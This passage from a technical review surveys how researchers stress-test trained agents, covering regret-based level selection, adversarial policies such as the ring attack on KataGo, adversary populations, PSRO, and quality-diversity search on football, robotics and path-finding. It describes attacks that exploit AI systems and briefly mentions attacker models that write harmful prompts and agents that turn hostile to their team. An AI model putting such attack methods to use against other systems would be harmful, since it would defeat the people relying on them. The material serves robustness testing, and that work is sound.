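| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

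The buffers were supposed to hold the student's hardest solvable levels, but the student already solved most of them. These levels were no more learnable than the random levels in the fifth row. The success rates come from students trained differently, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 0.02 and 0.22 is large.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings predicts its future reward badly. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, γ and λ are 1, and the student predicts the same value v throughout a run. PVL is then 1 − v for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so the expected PVL is p(1 − v), where p is the student's probability of success. MaxMC is 1 − v if the student has ever succeeded in the level. The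 true regret in a solvable level is 1 − p.

| Level | p | v | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the student always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student succeeds half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered, but the prediction is too low | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The arithmetic is my own. The last row has no regret, yet its PVL is higher than any level could reach with accurate predictions, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. Scores like this would fill a buffer with levels the student has already mastered. With accurate predictions, PVL would become learnability rather than regret, and the two differ most in levels where the student always fails.

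The criticism applies to the estimates of regret, not to regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also trained a robot on levels they knew to be solvable, choosing among them by a score of 1 − p, which comes close to true regret. The robot did about as well as one trained with their own method. When they used the same score to choose from all levels, it favoured unsolvable ones and the robot did poorly.

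### Scoring by learnability

The paper's own method, *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), measures success rates directly. In the single-robot task, it ran the policy on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, trained on the 100 with the highest learnability, and repeated this every 50 updates. Each round of sampling takes ten million simulation steps (own calculation), which is practical only because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a GPU. Training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR.

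To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, ran each agent ten times in every level and picked out the levels where that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again in those levels and reported only the new results, because an agent can do badly in a level by chance the first time. On the worst levels, SFL's agents were more robust than those of the regret-based methods in the robot task and a standard maze task. In a version with four robots, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation, while SFL did better than both. As published, SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward for other tasks.

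### Repairing the estimate

*TRACED* (Cho, Im et al., 2025) still uses regret but aims to estimate it more accurately. It splits regret into three terms: the error in the value function, the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the chosen one, and the difference in future value. PVL captures only the first term. The third depends partly on how well the agent can predict the results of its actions, so TRACED trains a model to predict the next state and adds the model's average error to PVL. It also gives higher priority to levels with high *co-learnability*, meaning that training on them was followed by lower difficulty in other levels.

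After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 22% more unseen mazes than ACCEL (in relative terms) and used 6% more computing time. It solved 70% on average with both additions, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. The evidence is weaker for very large mazes. On a 51 × 51 grid, TRACED solved 27% (± 23) after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% (± 25) after 20,000, a difference well within the spread.

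These figures measure the trained agent's performance, and better performance doesn't prove that the score is closer to true regret. Prediction error would also be high in a level that is random. In a group, the model has to predict the other agents too, so an erratic co-player could raise the score without revealing any fault in the student.

### When exact regret misleads

Beukman and colleagues describe a different problem, which would remain even if regret could be measured perfectly. In their example, an agent reaches a junction where the goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, and it cannot observe which level it is in. The right choice gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. Always going left gives a regret of 0 in one level and 2 in the other. Choosing at random with equal probability gives an expected regret of 1 in both, which is the lowest worst-case regret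 the agent can achieve. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the two junction levels, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the mazes.

Their solution, ReMiDi, works in rounds. Once the student reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, ReMiDi fixes the student's behaviour in the situations it has met so far. The teacher must then choose levels that the student can tell apart from the earlier ones. In tests with four simulated robots, the teacher could choose between walking tasks and tasks with a hidden correct action. Robots trained with ReMiDi later walked with average returns between 193 and 344, while those trained on the levels with the highest exact regret got between −50 and 126. Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to show the problem, which they say has rarely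 been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are imprecise.

Regret that no agent can remove may still be worth reporting for a collective. If two agents must each guess which of them should take a shared resource, neither is at fault for a wrong guess, but the designer could give them a way to communicate. The group should then be compared with the best possible group in a changed environment rather than with the best policy in the existing one.

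### From training to testing

A target under test no longer learns, so levels should be scored differently than in training. A teacher looks for levels that the student can learn from, whereas a tester most wants to find solvable levels in which the target always fails. Learnability scores those levels zero, and so do PVL and MaxMC when predictions are accurate, as the second row of the last table shows. None of the three can distinguish these levels from impossible ones. The fix that Rutherford and colleagues propose for training would therefore make a test worse. However, a fixed target can be run many times in the same level, so its success rate is easy to measure, and stored scores do not go out of date.

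A tester needs an outside reference, as in PAIRED or the differential version of adaptive stress testing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this with MADRID, which scores levels by a finished football policy's regret relative to a set of reference policies. No reference can beat the best policy, so apart from sampling noise, the measured regret never exceeds the true regret. A positive measured regret therefore indicates an avoidable failure, but zero may only mean that the references fail as well.

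This suits language-model agents better than PVL or MaxMC, which need a value function that such agents usually lack. Cost is the bigger obstacle. At one minute per run, ten runs in each of 5,000 levels would take about 35 days sequentially (own arithmetic), and adding a reference group would double that. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same.

The choice of reference also matters more for language models because different models may share the same weakness. In the energy experiment, all three model families overused the shared reserve when it renewed slowly. A tester who used one family as the reference for another would have counted much of the loss as unavoidable, even though the planner's policy avoided it.

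## What do trained adversarial agents reveal, and why use many of them?

A tester can train an opponent from scratch with the sole goal of beating the target, whereas MAESTRO draws co-players from earlier copies of the student. An opponent trained this way is called an *adversarial policy*. It exploits the weaknesses of its particular target and may lose to every other opponent.

### Freezing the target

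*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The tester first freezes the target's policy. Normally the next state of a game depends on the current state and both players' actions. A frozen target picks its action from the state by a fixed rule (possibly a random one), so the next state depends only on the current state and the adversary's action. This makes the game a Markov decision process, as in adaptive stress testing, so the tester can train the adversary by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training requires many games against the target but no access to its weights. The adversary can affect the target only by acting in the shared environment, as any other player could.

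The adversaries trained against simulated robots that had learned for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, which means training against versions of their own opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

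To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, not by blocking it. Strange behavior alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

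Some attacks failed. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling robot, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other targets, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did much worse with four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an opponent to observe.

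Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary won by lying in the runner's way and tripping it, a weakness the retraining had not fixed.

### A superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger target might have been harder to beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and it plays better with more search steps, or *visits*, per move. The adversary also used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. It trained first against early,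 weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training used, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

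They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

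The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These players therefore cannot be ranked in a single order of skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Against a network from May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After about half as much further training as it had originally received, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The developers added more adversarial positions in February 2024, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new ring attack that won 56% of games against a later network at 65,536 visits. Win rates were lower than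 in the original attack, so the retraining probably made attacks harder to find, but it had not removed the weakness by 2024.

### Why one adversary is a poor test

Reinforcement learning rewards an adversary only for winning, so once it has one reliable method, it gains little by looking for a second. In KataGo's case, the second adversary won all 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search, so the ring weakness was there before anyone patched the program. A tester who had trained one adversary, fixed the passing error and stopped would have missed the more serious fault.

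One remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starting points. If each training run has probability q of ending at a particular weakness, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1, five runs miss it 59% of the time, and a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of finding it (own arithmetic). More runs do not help if q is zero, for example because the learner always finds an easier weakness first. In that case, it can help to patch the easier weakness and train again, as Wang and colleagues did.

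Language-model attackers can also settle on a few types of attack. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train one model to write harmful prompts and another to refuse them. One of these, by Yun and colleagues, makes attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so that it looks for other types.

### Populations of three and five

A target that trains against one adversary can also become too specialised. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind stops. A robot trained against several adversaries has to be ready for wind from either side.

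They tested this on three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant). The adversary adds a limited push to the robot's motor commands and receives the negative of the robot's reward. With a population, the algorithm picks one adversary at random for each run and keeps the total number of training steps the same. They trained ten robots for each setting and tested them first with changed body mass and friction, then on eight held-out combinations of friction. The table gives average rewards, and its last column is for robots trained with domain randomisation over the mass and friction values used in the first test.

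| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first test | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, first test | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, first test | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
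| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary lowered the hopper's reward by 7% in the first test but nearly doubled it in the held-out test, which suggests that the method is unreliable rather than always harmful. Three adversaries did better than one in every row, although the difference was large only for the hopper. Domain randomisation did best for the hopper and the ant but worst for the half-cheetah, which learned to run well at low friction at the expense of its performance in other conditions.

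Vinitsky and colleagues found more direct evidence of over-specialisation by pairing hoppers with adversaries from other training runs. Hoppers trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while those trained against three did well against both groups. However, these adversaries only disturb the robot's movements, so they are closer to the disturbances in adaptive stress testing than to other agents in a group.

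In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used separate agents instead. They trained five Laser Tag targets per setting for 25 million steps, by self-play or against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. They then froze each target and trained three new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. The average adversary overtook the self-play targets after fewer than 15 million steps, and needed almost twice as many against targets trained with 80 opponents. But every opponent trained for as long as the target, so training against 80 opponents required 81 times as much computation as self-play. Adversaries that kept training still overtook the 80-opponent targets on average, while attacks on the self-play targets became less effective after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think this decline reflects unstable adversary training.

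Their second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real goal. They could not train a successful adversary until they added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 symbols. The rules and rewards stayed the same, and a perfect player would ignore the messages, but an adversary playing the informed role got almost twice the return of an ordinary opponent. Training the target against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and using more than two gave no further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. Two simple games are weak evidence for a general rule, but the channel result is relevant to collectives because it shows that a communication link can create a weakness even when it carries nothing useful.

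### Growing a population of best responses

Choosing the population's size in advance is wasteful if some opponents duplicate others. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, add opponents one at a time:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy, and record the average payoffs in a table, the *meta-game*.
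3. Use the table to give each player a mixture, which is a probability for each of its policies. A common choice is a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against the other player's mixture. Add this approximate *best response* to the population and return to step 2, until new policies no longer gain anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no response gains anything, and the process stops. Players who trained only against each other's latest policy would cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely.

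If the target is frozen, its side of the table has only one policy, so step 4 is the same as training an adversarial policy. PSRO therefore helps most when developers retrain the target after each failure, because the new version must do well against the old adversaries as well as the latest one. The StarCraft program AlphaStar used a related method in 2019. According to Zong and colleagues, its main agents trained against *exploiters*, which looked for their weaknesses, and against past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned.

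### Teammates that expose a weakness

Like MAESTRO's opponents, these adversaries expose faults in one agent. To find collective failures, a tester needs a cooperative game, where every player receives the same reward. An adversary trained to lower that reward could simply refuse to cooperate, and no target could do well with it. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, avoid this by training teammates to maximise *cooperative regret*:

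CR = V(teammate, best response) − V(teammate, target).

Here V is the expected total reward of a pair, and the best response is the partner that earns the most reward with this teammate. This is MAESTRO's regret for a co-player, applied to a shared reward. It is zero for a teammate with whom nobody can achieve anything, just as regret is zero for an impossible level.

Cooperative regret alone can still favour bad teammates, as one of their examples shows. The table gives the reward that the two players share.

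| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Target plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Target plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the target plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with a teammate that plays X and 1 − p with one that plays Y. A search that maximises regret therefore picks the teammate that plays Y, even though playing Y limits any partner to a reward of 1 when 5 is available. This teammate reveals a small mistake by the target, in a situation that no competent colleague would create.

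ROTATE therefore adds λ times the teammate's reward with its best response. Playing X now scores 5λ and playing Y scores 1 − p + λ, so the search picks X whenever λ is above 0.25 (own arithmetic). More generally, Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove that the chosen teammate's reward with its best response is at least

(λ R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1),

where R_max is the highest reward that any pair can reach and R_min is the target's lowest reward with any teammate. If λ is 1, the guarantee lies halfway between the two.

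This bound leaves a second loophole because it covers only runs that the teammate plays with its best response. A teammate could cooperate perfectly in those runs and sabotage every situation that arises only with the target, which would raise the target's regret without lowering the teammate's own score. ROTATE closes the loophole by also measuring regret and competence from the situations that the teammate and the target reach together, so some partner must be able to do well from those situations too.

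In a small game of up to five rounds, two players each choose one of two cooperative actions or a sabotage action every round. They gain 1 if their cooperative actions match. If either player sabotages, they lose 1 and the game ends. Teammates trained on regret from the start of the game almost always chose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

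In the main experiments, ROTATE alternates between generating a teammate against a frozen agent and training the agent with all the teammates generated so far. Wang, Nativi and colleagues tested it on a foraging game and five kitchen layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates for each. ROTATE earned a higher average reward than six other methods in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each player can work alone, a method that simply minimises the team's reward did best. Agents learned most from moderately competent teammates in one kitchen, while in the foraging game more competent teammates were always better.

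These scores measure how well the agent learned, but a tester can use the teammate generator alone. The failures it finds fit the definition of a collective failure well, because the teammate does well with its best response and the target may do well with others, yet the two do badly together. The competence requirement excludes faulty and hostile members, so a tester who worries about those, such as language-model agents that turn hostile to their team, needs to drop the requirement.

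### What a successful or failed attack proves

A target's *exploitability* is how much more its worst opponent can gain against it than against perfect play. A trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might exist. KataGo's losses therefore prove that it has a weakness, regardless of how the search found it. As with any search without a probability model, they do not show how often the weakness would matter. Before 2022, no ordinary opponent played the ring strategy often enough to expose the weakness, but once the records were public, people could copy the strategy.

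A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If the adversary that won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo had a true win rate of 6%, it would have lost all 50 about 5% of the time (own arithmetic). The result makes a high win rate unlikely for that adversary at that search setting, but further training produced an adversary that won almost half its games against the same network. The attack in Simple Push also failed until the experimenters changed the environment.

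A failed attack can provide evidence about how much computation a successful one would need. Czempin and Gleave measure robustness by the number of training steps an adversary needs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing power against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and think that much more retraining might make attacks require too much computing power to be practical. A tester who reports a failed attack should therefore state the training method, the number of runs and the computing power used.

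When testing a group, the tester should also state how many members the adversary controlled. In the compute example, a collapse requires twelve agents to retry immediately. If only ten of the others do so, an adversary that controls one agent and can do no worse than retry immediately will never cause a collapse, however long it trains.

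## How does quality-diversity search collect many different failures?

Training several adversaries does not guarantee that they will find different weaknesses. *Quality-diversity* (QD) search deliberately looks for variety. The tester first chooses the measured features that define different kinds of solution, and the search then returns many good solutions, each the best of its kind. In testing, a solution is a level or an agent mix, and a good one makes the target fail badly.

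### Novelty search

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms make random changes to their best solutions so far and keep the changes that raise the score. This works only if higher scores lead towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips two fingers more tightly as they pull apart. To escape, a person must first push their fingers together, which a score based on the distance between the fingers would penalise. Lehman and Stanley call such a score *deceptive*.

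Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the score. The experimenter defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm favours solutions that behave differently from those it has already seen. In a simulated maze, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search that followed the score, and in a second experiment its two-legged robots walked significantly further. Lehman and Stanley suggest that this works because the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search for new ones must move to more complex ones. They add that the method does not solve every problem.

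Most unusual behaviour is harmless, so a tester also needs the score. QD algorithms bring it back, but only to compare solutions of the same kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, credit Lehman and Stanley with the argument for this restriction, which is that if bacteria had to compete with bears on speed, nobody would find the fastest bacterium.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

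Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the basis of most of the work in this section. The tester chooses a score and one or more *descriptors*, which are the features that define a kind of solution. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals produces a grid, and each cell can hold one solution. The grid with its contents is the *archive*. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, run them, and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptor values. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
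2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal probability.
3. Copy its solution and make a small random change to the copy. This is the *mutation*.
4. Run the changed copy, and measure its score and descriptors.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If not, replace the occupant only if the copy has a higher score. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

ACCEL also edits stored levels, but it ranks all of them on one scale, so its buffer can fill up with versions of one hard level. MAP-Elites keeps a mediocre solution if nothing better exists in its cell, and that solution can be the starting point for a good one in another cell. Mouret and Clune looked for this effect in an experiment on designing small neural networks. Most stored networks descended from parents in nearby cells, but the ancestors of four randomly chosen networks came from many regions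 of the grid. Across 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites also found better individual networks than an evolutionary algorithm that optimized only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe these results as preliminary.

A cell may be empty because no solution has those descriptor values or because the search failed to find one, so a tester cannot treat an empty cell as safe.

### Reaching a collapse with a flat score

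In the compute example, the budget collapses when at least twelve of the twenty agents retry at once. The descriptor is the number of agents that retry at once, from 0 to 20, so the archive has 21 cells. The score is 1 if the budget collapses and 0 otherwise. Each trial picks a random agent and changes it to a random one of the other seven types. Suppose the random starting mixes have filled cells 0 to 3.

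Every mix below twelve scores zero, so the score gives no guidance, but the archive fills up anyway. Let k be the highest filled cell. A trial fills cell k + 1 if it starts from cell k (one of k + 1 filled cells), picks an agent that does not already retry at once, and changes that agent to the type that does. The probability of all three is

1/(k + 1) × (20 − k)/20 × 1/7,

so the expected number of runs is 140(k + 1)/(20 − k). Adding this up from k = 3 to k = 11 gives

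140 × (4/17 + 5/16 + 6/15 + 7/14 + 8/13 + 9/12 + 10/11 + 11/10 + 12/9) ≈ 862.

The search therefore reaches its first collapse after about 860 runs on average (own calculation), or a little over 14 hours at one minute per run.

The archive matters because random changes tend to undo progress. In a mix with eleven agents that retry at once, a random change removes one of them 55% of the time and adds a twelfth only 6% of the time. A search that kept only its latest mix would usually drift back to fewer such agents. MAP-Elites keeps the mix with eleven in its archive and can return to it as often as necessary.

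The finished archive also shows that the danger starts at cell 12, since cells 0 to 11 score zero and cells 12 to 20 score one. Filling all 21 cells takes about 7,700 runs, 2,800 of them for the last cell alone (own calculation), because the algorithm runs as many trials on cells it finished long ago as on the frontier.

MAP-Elites is unnecessary for this task because, as Mouret and Clune point out, the method isn't needed when one can step directly through the descriptor values. Here a tester could build one mix for each count and run 21 tests. The algorithm is useful when the descriptor, such as the longest queue or the share of requests that the service refused, can only be measured after a run, because nobody then knows in advance which mixes belong in which cell.

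### Football positions that a strong team misplays

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that combines MAP-Elites with regret to search for weaknesses in a trained team of agents. It was tested on TiZero, a program that plays eleven-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier learned programs by a wide margin. Its ten agents share one neural network and each control one outfield player, while the game's own software controls the goalkeepers.

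A level is the starting positions of the twenty outfield players and the ball, or 42 numbers (own arithmetic). Each run ends when a team scores or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps for a full match. The descriptor is the position of the ball, which places the level in one of 160 equal cells on the field.

To estimate regret, MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots. Each reference has its own set of 160 cells, so the archive has 8,160 cells in total. The score is

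V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if nobody does. In other words, the reference takes over one of the teams, and MADRID measures how much better it does than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent. Chance affects the simulator, so MADRID averages the result over four repeats.

The search starts with random levels for each reference. It then repeatedly takes a stored level with its reference, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, re-estimates the regret and updates the archive. Samvelyan and colleagues used a version of MAP-Elites called CMA-ME, which draws changes from a bell-shaped distribution and moves that distribution towards changes that recently improved the archive. One run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on a single graphics card.

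The MADRID paper compares MADRID with two reduced versions of itself, using three random seeds. The "targeted" version kept the archive but generated every new level from scratch instead of editing a stored one. It did about as well as MADRID early on and then fell behind, so editing stored levels accounts for the later gains. The "random" version also generated every level from scratch but kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than every reference on random levels.

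In about 90% of the levels that MADRID produced, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. The reference scored a goal in about 70% of them, and in most of the others neither side scored. The most severe level reported had an estimated regret of 1.75. Over four repeats, that means the reference scored and TiZero conceded in three, and the fourth differed by one goal (own arithmetic). High-regret levels eventually covered the whole field, but regret was generally highest when the ball was near the goal the reference was attacking. Later versions of TiZero, used as references, exposed more severe failures than earlier ones, which is consistent with a stronger reference giving a tighter lower bound on regret.

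These percentages describe positions that the search selected because TiZero played them badly, so they do not measure how often TiZero errs in a match.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranking levels and described eleven weaknesses. TiZero often passes to teammates who are clearly offside and sometimes shoots into its own goal for no apparent reason. Near the opponent's goal, it hesitates, shoots from narrow angles and ignores teammates in better positions. Its agents always sprint, yet three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. In several levels, the whole team ran back to defend while the ball was close to the other goal, which left one attacker without support.

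Some of these are faults of individual players, and a test with one attacker and a goalkeeper would probably reveal the narrow-angle shots. The offside passes, missed passes and mistaken retreat are closer to collective failures because they depend on where the teammates are. But the search does not require starting positions to arise in real play, so some of the errors may never occur in a match.

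### Realistic scenes for robots that work with people

Realism matters even more when the aim is to find out whether a robot is safe around people. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews several years of QD work on this problem and opens with the example of a robot that helps a person steam vegetables. The person normally empties the boiling water into the sink before the robot puts the pot back on the stove. In a home where the stove is far from the sink, the person gets distracted and leaves the pot full, and the robot drops it because it is too heavy for the arm to carry at full stretch. Tests with attentive users, or in a kitchen where the stove and sink are close together, would miss this failure.

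In the QD version of this test, one descriptor is how rationally the simulated person behaves and another is the distance from the pot to the stove. The score rises as the team's performance falls. Randomly generated scenes would leave many cells empty, partly because objects placed at random are rarely very close together or very far apart.

To keep scenes realistic, the search uses a generative model, a neural network trained on scenes that people designed. The model turns a short list of numbers into a new scene in the same style, and the search varies those numbers instead of placing objects directly. These scenes can still be invalid, for instance because the pot is out of reach, so an optimisation program then makes the smallest edit that satisfies a list of rules. In the cooking game Overcooked, the search used descriptors for how often both players moved at once and how often they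 got stuck. It produced a kitchen in which everything useful was beside one player in a narrow corridor, where that player blocked the other.

To save simulator runs, the search uses a *surrogate model*, a network that predicts a scene's score and descriptors without simulating it. The search alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the QD algorithm searches using the surrogate's predictions and fills a provisional archive. In the outer loop, the tester runs a sample from that archive in the real simulator, stores the true results in the final archive and retrains the surrogate on them. The early predictions are poor, but the search still proposes scenes that the network predicts will differ from one another, and training on varied examples improves the network.

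Another difficulty is that every run that hits the time limit has the same score, so the search can't tell which way to go from there. CMA-ME ranks a new solution by how much it improves on the one already stored. If it finds five solutions worth 100 in the same empty cell, the improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the search leaves. A later version, CMA-MAE, compares each new solution with a threshold t that rises gradually:

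t ← (1 − α)t + αf,

where f is the new solution's score and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the same five solutions count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search explores the region for longer. When all scores are equal, the thresholds rise fastest in the cells that the search visits most, and it moves to the others. The thresholds have to start below the common score for this to work. In the compute example, where that score is zero, a threshold that started at zero would never move.

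Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied these techniques to two tasks, which Nikolaidis describes. In one, a person puts a label on one of three packages while the robot stamps another, and the robot has to guess which package the person is heading for. The search varied the positions of the packages and the behaviour of the simulated person. It found several different causes of long delays:

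- The person moved too fast for the robot to guess the goal, and both went to the same package.
- The robot guessed correctly, but the arrangement of packages forced its arm towards the limits of its joints, and it had to plan again.
- The two worked on different packages until only one was left to finish, and then one had to wait for the other.

In the other task, the person steers the robot with a joystick while the robot infers the target and helps. In the archive, the robot never ran out of time when the objects were more than a certain distance apart, however erratic the steering. When they were closer together, the robot failed in some arrangements even with near-perfect steering. Patterns like this are an advantage of QD search over finding a single worst case, because an engineer can see from them which factor to change. In earlier work, Nikolaidis and a colleague used such failures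 to correct the way the robot chose its movements.

Bhatt and colleagues also reproduced failures from their search in real-world interactions, which is better evidence than simulation alone. The generative model makes the rooms realistic, but Nikolaidis lists simulating realistic human behaviour as work still to be done.

### Maps that defeat planners for many robots

*QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies QD search to planners, the programs that guide large groups of robots. In *multi-agent path finding*, each robot on a grid has a start and a goal, and no two robots may occupy the same tile or swap places in one step. Researchers usually test new planners on a standard set of 33 maps, so planners may become specialised to those maps.

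QD-MAPPER generates maps of 32 × 32 tiles, 30% to 70% of them obstacles. It also draws maps with a neural network that repeatedly redraws each tile according to its neighbours, and the search varies the network's parameters. An optimisation program then edits the map as little as possible so that all the free tiles connect. The two descriptors are the number of obstacles and how much the map's mix of 3 × 3 tile patterns differs from that of a set of maze maps. Each search evaluated 10,000 maps, with five sets of starts and goals per map.

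For four of the six planners tested, including LaCAM3, PBS and EECBS, the score was computing time, with a limit of 20 seconds. The other two, PIBT and LTF, move the robots step by step and can end in *deadlock*, where some robots never arrive, so the search tried to lower the share of robots that reached their goals. Of the six, LTF is closest to a group of separate agents, since each robot follows a shared learned policy and sees only its own neighbourhood. A deadlock is a collective failure because in a connected map any robot has a route to its goal if the others are out of the way.

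LaCAM3 had reportedly solved 99% of the standard benchmark. The search found many maps on which LaCAM3 ran out of time, typically with long corridors joined by a single tile. When Qian and colleagues tested LaCAM3 on three of these maps with 200 new sets of starts and goals, it solved 11%, 5% and 18%. On one map, PBS reported in all 200 cases that it had found no solution, rather than running out of time. Qian and colleagues interpret this as incompleteness, meaning that PBS can stop without finding a solution even when one exists.

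The failures alone do not prove that the planners are weak, because some of the problems may have had no solution. For example, two robots in a one-tile-wide corridor with closed ends can never swap places. Unlike regret, computing time does not distinguish a weak planner from an impossible task.

A second version of the search avoids much of this difficulty by looking for maps with a large performance gap between two planners, since a problem that either planner solves must be solvable. The results showed that which planner looks better depends on the choice of test maps. An earlier comparison on six standard maps had favoured EECBS over PBS on five. On one map the search found, EECBS solved 95.5% of the problems and PBS 69.5%, but on another EECBS solved 56.5% and PBS 96.5%. Earlier tests on warehouse maps had favoured LTF over PIBT, but PIBT did better by 5 to 10 percentage points on most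 maps where more than half the tiles were obstacles.

These searches varied only the maps. Qian and colleagues set the number of robots by hand, at 50, 100 or 150 depending on the planner, and suggest varying it in future work.

### What the descriptors leave out

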